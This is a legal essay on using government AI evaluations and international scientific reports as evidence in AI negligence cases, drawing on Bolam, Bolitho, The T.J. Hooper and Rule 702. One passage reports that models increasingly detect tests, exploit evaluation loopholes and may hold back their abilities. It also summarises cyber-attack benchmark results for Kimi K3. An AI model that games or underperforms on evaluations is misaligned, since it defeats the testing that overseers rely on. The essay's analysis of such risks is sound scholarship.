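# AI Safety Institutes and International Scientific Reports as Expert Authority in Court

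## How courts decide questions that need experts

Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In a negligence claim against an AI developer, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company took reasonable care when it built, tested and released its model. Few judges and fewer jurors could decide this without help, so each side calls experts. Experts on AI safety disagree about how much testing is enough and which safeguards are worth having.

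A court in that position may want evidence from a source that neither side is paying. It could use an official scientific statement, meaning a finding, classification, test result or assessment that a government or an international scientific body publishes. In AI, the most likely sources are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the International AI Safety Report. How a court could use such a statement depends on the question to be decided and on who in the courtroom decides it.

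### The elements of negligence

A claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, that the breach caused the harm, and that she suffered damage that the law compensates. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position.

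In England, these elements probably cover AI without new legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not apply. Its statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

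Duty may be a claimant's first obstacle. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thought that developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty to the people their products affect, while developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build) are generally less exposed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the taskforce's view that such a developer could still be liable for creating a "source of danger".

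Foreseeability and causation are hard to establish because nobody can fully predict what a model will do. A developer might argue that the harmful output was unforeseeable, or that the model's own "decision" came between the company and the injury. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce responded by comparing models to children, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation back to a careless adult. Where several careless parties contribute to one injury, a claimant may need to prove only that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage, not that the harm would have been avoided without it. Mishcon de Reya noted that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this approach should not apply in AI cases.

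In England, a judge sitting alone normally decides both the law and the facts in a negligence case. In the United States, the judge rules on the law, including whether a duty exists, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the harm.

### Divided experts in England

In the leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The psychiatrists who testified at the trial in February 1957 disagreed about how to give the treatment. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* recounts that the patient's expert called the decision not to restrain him by hand "foolhardy" and said that he always warned patients of the hazards. Others thought it unnecessary to mention the risk of fracture,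 and one feared that full details might drive a patient away.

Mr Justice McNair told the jury to measure the doctor against "the ordinary skilled man" in that line of work, who need not have the highest skill (quoted in Keown, 1995, *The Rise and Rise of "the Bolam Test"*). A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English courts no longer use juries in such cases (MDDUS, *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*), so the judge now applies McNair's test to the evidence.

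Forty years later the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, put a limit on the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, sets out the facts. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses called a senior doctor about two bad episodes, but she did not come. In a third episode his heart stopped, which left him with severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come or sent a deputy. But a visit would have saved him only if she had put a tube into his airway, and she testified that she would not have done so. The trial judge believed her, so the remaining question was whether a competent doctor could properly have decided against the tube.

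Five experts said that any competent doctor would have used the tube. Three said that the boy's symptoms did not call for it. The judge had some sympathy with the claimant's argument that the tube was the safe option, but he thought that acting on it would mean substituting his own views for those of medical experts, so he found for the health authority. The Lords upheld his decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", but that doing so would very seldom be right.

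The trial judge had decided for himself what this doctor would have done, which was a question of fact. But he declined to choose between the experts on what a competent doctor could properly do. *The Bolam Test Lives On* criticises that reluctance. The criticism has some merit, because five specialists had given him grounds for preferring their view, and he could have done so without relying on a medical opinion of his own.

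Judges have occasionally found a professional negligent even though respected peers defended the conduct. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor withheld penicillin from a patalthough he knew that her infected skin carried organisms that could lead to septicaemia. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still upheld a finding of negligence, and Lord Justice Sachs wanted judges to examine gaps in professional practice closely, "particularly if the risk can be easily and inexpensively avoided". Lord Browne-Wilkinson's other example involved Hong Kong solicitors, and judges, being lawyers, probably find it easier to condemn a lawyer's habits than a doctor's. AI engineers' habits would be even less familiar to them. A published scientific assessment that explained why a common practice was unsafe might give a judge the basis for rejecting experts' views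 that the trial judge in *Bolitho* felt he lacked.

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court decided that the test no longer governs a doctor's duty to advise patients, as Tan (2024) describes in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*. The test still governs clinical judgment. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a Scottish appeal, the same court held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. One of its reasons was consistency with medical expertise and guidance.

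How much of this applies to an AI company is uncertain. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a case note for surveyors, treats the test as the one for professional negligence in every field, but nobody has settled whether training an AI model is a profession in that sense. In Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, the lawyer Caroline Hearn warned that even a widespread market practice may not protect established professionals if a court later finds it substandard. If a developer could rely on *Bolam*, however, the test would favour it heavily. A claimant who proved that most experts wanted a particular precaution would still lose on breach if a responsible minority did not want it and had reasons that survived logical analysis.

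### Divided experts in the United States

American courts apply a standard of reasonable care and treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what that standard requires. In the classic case, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day that would have sent a prudent captain into shelter, but the radios on both tugs, which belonged to the captains, did not work. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with receivers.

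Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful new device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". That statement was broader than the case required, because Hand also found that there was no custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he could rely on the simpler argument that where some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. This second argument may be more useful against an AI developer that skips a test its competitors run.

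Later courts have both relied on custom and overridden it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (New York, 1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, the jury heard evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming the industry standard for bathtub enclosures, and could count that against a landlord who had kept ordinary glass. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Washington Supreme Court held that it could set the standard itself and find them negligent as a matter of law, according to Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a digest of later citations.

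Before jurors hear an expert, the judge screens the testimony. The Supreme Court gave federal trial judges that job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and listed factors to consider: whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, the method's error rate, what standards control its use, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. The list is flexible. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended the screening to engineers and other experts who are not scientists.

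Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), now requires the party calling an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. Its drafters wanted to correct judges who confused admissibility (whether a court may receive evidence at all) with weight (how much the evidence counts once it is in). Many judges had let juries hear experts whose testimony had little factual basis, treating that weakness as a matter of weight alone. DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* found courts and commentators still divided eighteen months later over whether the new wording had changed much.

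Even a strict judge does not decide which expert is right at this stage. The party has to show only that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both meet the standard. If all eight *Bolitho* witnesses met it in an American court, the jurors would be free to believe the five or the three. But according to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code, when an expert claims to follow professional standards and yet reaches a conclusion that others in the field would not reach, the judge may fairly suspect that the expert has not applied the methods faithfully. An official account of what the field thinks could therefore matter when the judge decides whether to let the jury hear the expert.

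### Four uses of an official scientific statement

Lawyers can use an official scientific statement in four ways, and a statement that works well for the first may be useless for the others.

An expert report can show that a danger was known, or that a careful defendant would have known of it. The Arlington weather forecasts were used this way in *The T.J. Hooper*, though they were not very accurate. The evening forecast was for winds "becoming fresh to strong", but a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour followed and lasted five hours or more. The inaccuracy hardly mattered for this purpose, because the warning was available in time and was serious enough for a prudent captain to act on. The master of the *Montrose* said he would have put into shelter if he had received a forecast like it.

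A party can also offer a statement as proof of a fact. Suppose the tug owner had denied that there was a gale, and the barge owner had produced the weather bureau's log of wind speeds for that day. The log's value as proof would depend on its accuracy, and so on where the instrument stood, when someone read it, and whether it worked. The barge owner would also have to show that the log was admissible under the hearsay rules, which generally bar using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true.

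The third use is to show what experts think. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the US president, reviewed the forensic testimony that American courts were hearing. Capra (2024), the reporter of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, recalls that a co-chair of the project asked him whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as a pretext for a long note on forensic evidence. Capra said no, but the panel's report still convinced him that the problem needed attention. Although that case involved rule-making, a litigant at trial would use such a report in much the same way, to tell lawyers what scientists think of a method. Its value then depends on whether it represents the views of the field or of one camp within it. Some scholars would go further and have courts follow expert consensus.

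Lastly, a rule of law can make a statement binding, so that the judge must accept its conclusion without deciding the question afresh. For example, if a statute closed a port whenever the weather bureau issued a gale warning, a court trying a captain who sailed anyway would not reconsider the forecast, because the warning alone would have closed the port. Without such a rule, the judge or jury is free to disagree with even the most distinguished scientific panel.

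### Why judges want a neutral source

Four other tows were heading north on the day before the *T.J. Hooper* gale. Their captains received the morning forecast or something like it, and all four put into the Delaware Breakwater. They had no lawsuit in mind, and nobody was paying them for an opinion. Judge Hand was plainly delighted to have their evidence, writing that "Courts have not often such evidence of the opinion of impartial experts". Courts usually hear two sets of witnesses paid by opposing sides.

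American judges have made that distrust part of how they screen experts. The notes to Rule 702 list several factors, including whether an expert's opinion grew out of research independent of the litigation or was developed expressly for testifying. Another factor is whether the expert is being as careful as in ordinary professional work outside paid consulting. A public body that publishes its findings before anyone has sued does well on both factors, because it has no client in the case and could not have shaped its conclusions to suit one.

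A government report may still be wrong, or may never have considered the precaution the parties are arguing about, and a lawyer cannot cross-examine a document. Jurors may also give it too much credit because it carries the government's authority. The advisory committee note to Rule 702 raises a similar concern about witnesses. It finds "much to be said" for not calling them "experts" in front of a jury, in case the court seems to lend its own authority to their opinions.

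## What the AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report publish

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Both test AI models, publish some of the results, and help write guidance on how to test. The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis of existing studies that a team of researchers writes at the request of governments, and it contains no new tests. A lawyer looking for a description of what a careful AI developer does would find almost nothing in the test results, a good deal of indirect material in the synthesis, and a few instructions in the guidance, most of them heavily qualified.

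### How the institutes choose and test models

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published before the institute changed its name, lists several techniques. Testers can ask a model a set of questions and compare its answers with those of other models. They can have specialists try to break its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They can compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with an ordinary search engine. They can also test the model as an agent, meaning that it plans for itself and uses tools such as a web browser.

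AISI wrote that it could not test every model. It chooses those that seem most likely to have harmful capabilities, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and how many people will have access. A court should therefore infer nothing from the absence of an AISI report on a particular model. AISI also publishes only some of its findings, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results.

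### DeepSeek V4 Pro: about eight months behind

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and published the results on 1 May. The test used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, to check that its own equipment and settings were not lowering the model's performance.

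Scores on different benchmarks are hard to combine, because 90% on an easy test may be less impressive than 40% on a hard one. CAISI used a version of item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model gets a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a one-half chance of solving the task. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and converted θ to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), DeepSeek should solve it about a quarter of the time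 (odds of 1 to 3).

DeepSeek's model was "eight months behind the frontier" in the sense that it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Some of CAISI's scores show how the two evaluations could reach different results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
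|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

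DeepSeek is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests but well behind on the last three. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on either. A model can do well on a public test partly because its training data included the answers, and that may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the hacking puzzles come from a university's online platform and DeepSeek did nearly as badly on those (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the puzzles). DeepSeek may be worse at that sort of work.

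Keeping test questions secret makes a score harder to inflate, but it also prevents a defendant's expert from rerunning the test. A judge who wants methods to be checkable may object to that.

The eight-month figure measures only capability. CAISI did not report whether the model refuses dangerous requests or what checks DeepSeek ran before release. A model eight months behind the best could easily be more dangerous if its safeguards were weaker. The figure would change if CAISI weighted the five fields differently.

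### Kimi K3: none in 41 and one in ten

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model's ability to attack computer systems and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The model must write code to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the strongest models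 reached it on an average of 20.

In the second test, the model had to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between step 28 and step 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

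AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can, without human help, attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone tells it to and it already has a way into the network. They acknowledged that, unlike a real company, the simulation has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and includes a route to the target that the designers built in.

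One success is enough to prove that Kimi K3 can complete this attack. It is very weak evidence of how often it would. Suppose the model succeeds with some fixed probability p on each attempt. The standard exact method for a 95% interval finds the lowest and highest values of p that fit reasonably well with one success in ten. At the lower limit, the chance of getting one or more successes is only 2.5%:

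1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0025.

At the upper limit, the chance of getting one success or none is only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.445.

The interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. An expert who told a jury that Kimi K3 "succeeds 10% of the time" would be giving the best single estimate, but the data would also fit a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts or nearly half the time. Comparisons between models require the same caution. Two of the strongest models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and the exact interval for six in ten runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is the weaker attacker, because it uses information from all the failed attempts.

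Zero out of 41 looks more solid. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of flaws of this type, the same method would put the true success rate between zero and about 9%. But all 41 are in one piece of software, and nobody suggests that they are a random sample of the flaws attackers meet. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a statistical report, distinguishes two things a score could mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Claimants will nearly always need generalized accuracy, because the harm they allege will have happened outside the benchmark.

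The comparison with American models can also mislead. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. For the American models, the testers had the system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most that each model could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. The ranking therefore compares abilities, not products, and a reader who missed the note about safeguards could conclude that the American companies were selling the most dangerous tools.

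### What the institutes decline to certify

AISI and CAISI published the Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can do very little to get them back. If the institutes had wanted to say that a careful developer would wait or add safeguards first, they had good reason to say it then. Their assessment contains no advice to Moonshot, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek contains none either.

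This fits how AISI described its job in 2024, when it wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It told companies that it gave feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It also said it was not a regulator and was not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. A developer who argued in court that AISI had tested its model and cleared it for release would be claiming an approval that AISI does not give.

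The sentence about warranties is less damaging to claimants than it may seem. It covers feedback to the companies, and public bodies include such clauses mainly to avoid being sued. It does not show that a particular published result is wrong. AISI wrote the sentence when it had about two dozen researchers and the field had, in its words, "virtually no established standards of best practice". The joint assessment of Kimi K3, more than two years later, has no warranty clause. AISI and CAISI instead called the results preliminary, said they rested on a small set of benchmarks, and listed the ways the simulated network was unrealistic. These specific limits are more useful to a court than a general disclaimer, because an expert can say how much each one matters.

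### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to get a shared account of what scientists know about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026, with shorter "key updates" in between. The second edition is narrower. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so a claimant with a complaint about one of those would have to use the first edition.

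More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, many of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to an advisory panel and a group of senior researchers, as well as to civil society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Any of these five companies might one day be a defendant in a case where a lawyer cites the report. The writers considered all the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate.

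Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated the advisory panel's members. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content, so a lawyer would be wrong to tell a judge that 30 governments stand behind the text. The contributors' page also states that the report "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach".

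The disclaimer is even broader. It says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 100 experts contributed, but none of them has endorsed any particular sentence. A lawyer who wants to use the report to show what experts think can therefore say that a large, well-qualified group produced it after wide review, but not that the group agrees with the passage she is reading out.

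AISI also runs part of the report's secretariat. Nine AISI staff served on it for the 2026 edition, along with five people from Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. The British Crown owns the report's copyright. If an AISI test and the report agree, a court should not treat them as coming from unconnected bodies.

### Disagreement and uncertainty in the report

Bengio and colleagues separate risks that have already caused documented harm from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. Within the first group, they distinguish between knowing that something happens and knowing how often. Criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how serious it is are limited. Where opinion about the future is divided, they set out the possibilities without choosing between them. They consider three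 paths for AI progress until 2030 plausible: it could slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. The second edition also draws on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to be more specific about what might happen.

A civil court decides facts on the balance of probabilities. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so the word is nearly useless for proving that something happened. It may be enough to establish foreseeability, because a careful person takes precautions against some unlikely dangers, particularly when the harm would be great.

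An annual report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. According to a study that the UN's scientific panel on AI later cited, the length of task that leading systems can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a published figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight after a year. This matters less in negligence cases than elsewhere, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. The edition that was current when the developer acted is quite good evidence of that.

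Bengio and colleagues warn in the report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Because this also applies to the institutes' own tests, AISI or CAISI finding a dangerous ability is more informative than their failing to find one. A model that completes an attack is capable of it, but a model that fails may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back.

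The 2026 International AI Safety Report has about fifty pages on managing risk. It is written for policymakers, and it describes current practices without making specific policy recommendations. For instance, it notes that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that most such efforts were voluntary. An expert witness could use this material to show what is usual in the industry or what precautions exist, but she would have to make her own argument that the defendant should have taken them. The lack of policy recommendations should not prevent her from doing so, because whether governments should regulate AI is a different question from whether one company was careless.

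### The UN's scientific panel

Since 2026 there has been a second international synthesis. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution on 26 August 2025, and its 40 members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the United States voted against. An American defendant would probably mention that vote.

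The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was ready for 1 July, after the panel first met in March. It is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so, like the International AI Safety Report, it contains no instructions for developers. Its disclaimer is more helpful to a litigant because it presents the content as "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point and the UN does not adopt the consensus as its own. The International AI Safety Report avoids making such a claim about what its experts believe.

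Some of the panel's findings would interest a court. Companies design most of the safety tests they take, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel writes that without independent testing like that done on drugs and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also found limited evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work.

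The panel and the International AI Safety Report share leadership and advisers, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent sources. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the report, sit on the panel. The panel also cites the report for its remark about goodwill.

At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). He was talking to governments, but a claimant's lawyer could make the same point against a developer. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) press release. Before then it may publish shorter briefs, and its list of subjects includes how well AI governance instruments work. A brief on that subject could be more useful in a negligence case than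 anything in the preliminary report.

### Guidance on how to test

Most of the guidance from the institutes is for people who run evaluations. The UK and the US belong to a ten-member network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the network advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before they start, and to check that the benchmark measures it. If a computer marks the answers, they should compare a sample of its marks with human judgments. They should also try hard to get the model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

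The guidance has large gaps from a court's point of view. It does not cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, or how to measure the likelihood that a model will behave in a certain way. The parties' experts would probably spend most of their time on those questions.

NIST has covered similar ground in a numbered series, AI 800. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and described its contents as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary use. NIST asked the public which of the practices already existed and which were only emerging, so anyone citing the draft as evidence of what the industry usually does would have to address that uncertainty.

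Developers are among the intended readers of AI 800-2, so the draft has some bearing on the standard of care. If a claimant alleges that a company tested its model carelessly, the draft provides a neutral description of careful testing. It does not cover which dangers to test for or what to do when the results are bad.

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, March 2026) lists problems with monitoring models after release, drawn from a literature review and three workshops CAISI held with practitioners. The gaps include a "lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools", and one open question is whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. A developer accused of failing to monitor its model could cite this in its defense. In an American court that would not be a complete answer, because Judge Hand held tug owners liable for not having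 radios even though he found no settled custom of having them.

### The closest thing to instructions for developers

One document in the series, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), does address developers directly on how to prevent harm. It is the second public draft of AI 800-1, issued when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. It covers large general-purpose models that could help someone do serious damage, for example by making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. It sets seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish what the company does to manage the risk.

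Some of NIST's recommendations are demanding. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the company should develop it only when the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated", and should "adjust or halt further development" if it learns that this risk has risen. If the company cannot adequately manage the risk of misuse before release, it should decide whether to change or delay the release. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the company estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world, because attackers may keep learning after release. The margin should be larger where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. NIST also suggests that, before publishing a model's weights, the developer offer the model through an interface it controls.

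For each practice, NIST lists documents that could show what the company did, such as a summary of its security measures or its reasons for believing that the risk of a release was under control. A claimant could use the list to decide which internal records to request. If a record did not exist, she could ask the company's witnesses why.

A defendant could point out that the guidelines are voluntary, that the January 2025 version is a draft for comment, and that many of the recommendations begin with "Consider". NIST writes that its practices "may not be appropriate for all contexts" and that other practices may achieve the same objectives. Companies can meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate".

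A deeper difficulty is that words like "sufficiently" and "adequately" leave open the question the court has to decide. At one point NIST does give a standard, but the company sets it. The record of a release decision should explain that the risks were within "the organization's risk tolerances". Negligence law does not let defendants choose how much risk other people should bear, so a company with a very high tolerance for risk could follow this part of the draft perfectly and still be negligent.

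The draft also covers only deliberate misuse, and NIST expressly excludes accidental harm to public safety. The UN panel mentions lawsuits alleging that people died after chatbots responded badly to their suicidal thoughts. The most detailed official guidance for developers would not apply to a case like that, where nobody set out to misuse the model.

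## How an official report gets into evidence

A government evaluation of an AI model is hearsay if a party offers it to prove its results and the people who ran the tests do not testify. The other side cannot ask them why they chose those tests, what they left out, or whether a better prompt would have changed the score. American courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, while English civil courts admit it and then decide how much weight to give it.

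A report offered only to show that a developer had received a warning is not hearsay, because it is not offered to prove that the warning was correct. A claimant needs a hearsay exception when her case depends on the report being right, for example when she uses an evaluation to prove that a model could have carried out the attack that damaged her company.

### The American exception for public records

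Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) admits certain records and statements of a public office. Its drafters assumed that officials generally do their work properly and would rarely remember the details without the record. The current text, as reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch, covers an office's own activities, things its staff observed under a legal duty to report, and, in civil cases, "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation". An AI evaluation would normally have to qualify as factual findings.

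For years federal courts disagreed about whether that phrase excluded an investigator's opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Beech Aircraft Corporation v. Rainey* (1988). In July 1982 a Navy training plane crashed in Alabama, killing the instructor, Barbara Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the companies that had built and serviced the plane, alleging that a defect in the fuel system had cut the engine's power. The companies blamed the pilots, relying partly on a report by William Morgan, a Navy officer who had investigated the crash in the six weeks after it happened.

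Morgan divided his report into findings of fact, opinions and recommendations. Under "opinions" he wrote that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened, but that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from the plane ahead. The trial judge first ruled that the jury could see only the factual findings, but let in most of the opinions the day before the trial. The jury found for the companies. An appeals court ordered a new trial because its own precedent limited the exception to facts.

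The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court on this point. The House committee had wanted opinions kept out of evidence, while the Senate committee had wanted them admitted. The Court thought the Senate's reading fitted the text better, and it doubted that facts could be reliably separated from opinions. For example, one of Morgan's "findings of fact" was that the engine was running at reduced power when the plane hit the ground, but he presumably inferred that from the wreckage, which made it an opinion. An official conclusion can therefore go to the jury if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. The Court left open whether an official's legal conclusions also qualify, so a government statement that a developer was "negligent" might still be inadmissible.

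A judge can admit part of a report and exclude the rest. In *Beech* the trial judge kept out Morgan's step-by-step reconstruction of the flight as "nothing but a possible scenario". Without objection from Rainey's side, the judge also struck out a sentence in which Morgan declined to rule out a loss of power, so the jury received a firmer opinion than Morgan had written.

A lawyer should be quick to object when the other side quotes an AI evaluation selectively, and *Beech* gives her grounds. Rainey's widower, also a Navy flight instructor, had argued in a long letter that the engine failed. The companies' lawyers questioned him about two passages that seemed to help them, and the trial judge stopped his own lawyer from bringing out the rest. The Supreme Court held that this was an error because the jury needed the rest of the letter to understand those passages. Likewise, if a claimant tells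 jurors that Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network, Moonshot should be able to show them the page where AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the network had no defenders.

### When a judge will not trust a public record

A party that wants to keep out a public record has to show that the record is untrustworthy, as the law firm TKK Law explains. The drafters of the rule suggested that judges consider four factors: how soon the investigation took place, how skilled or experienced the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the authors might have been biased because they expected a lawsuit. Judges can also consider other factors. The concern about bias comes from a 1943 case in which a railway tried to use its own driver's account of an accident at a crossing.

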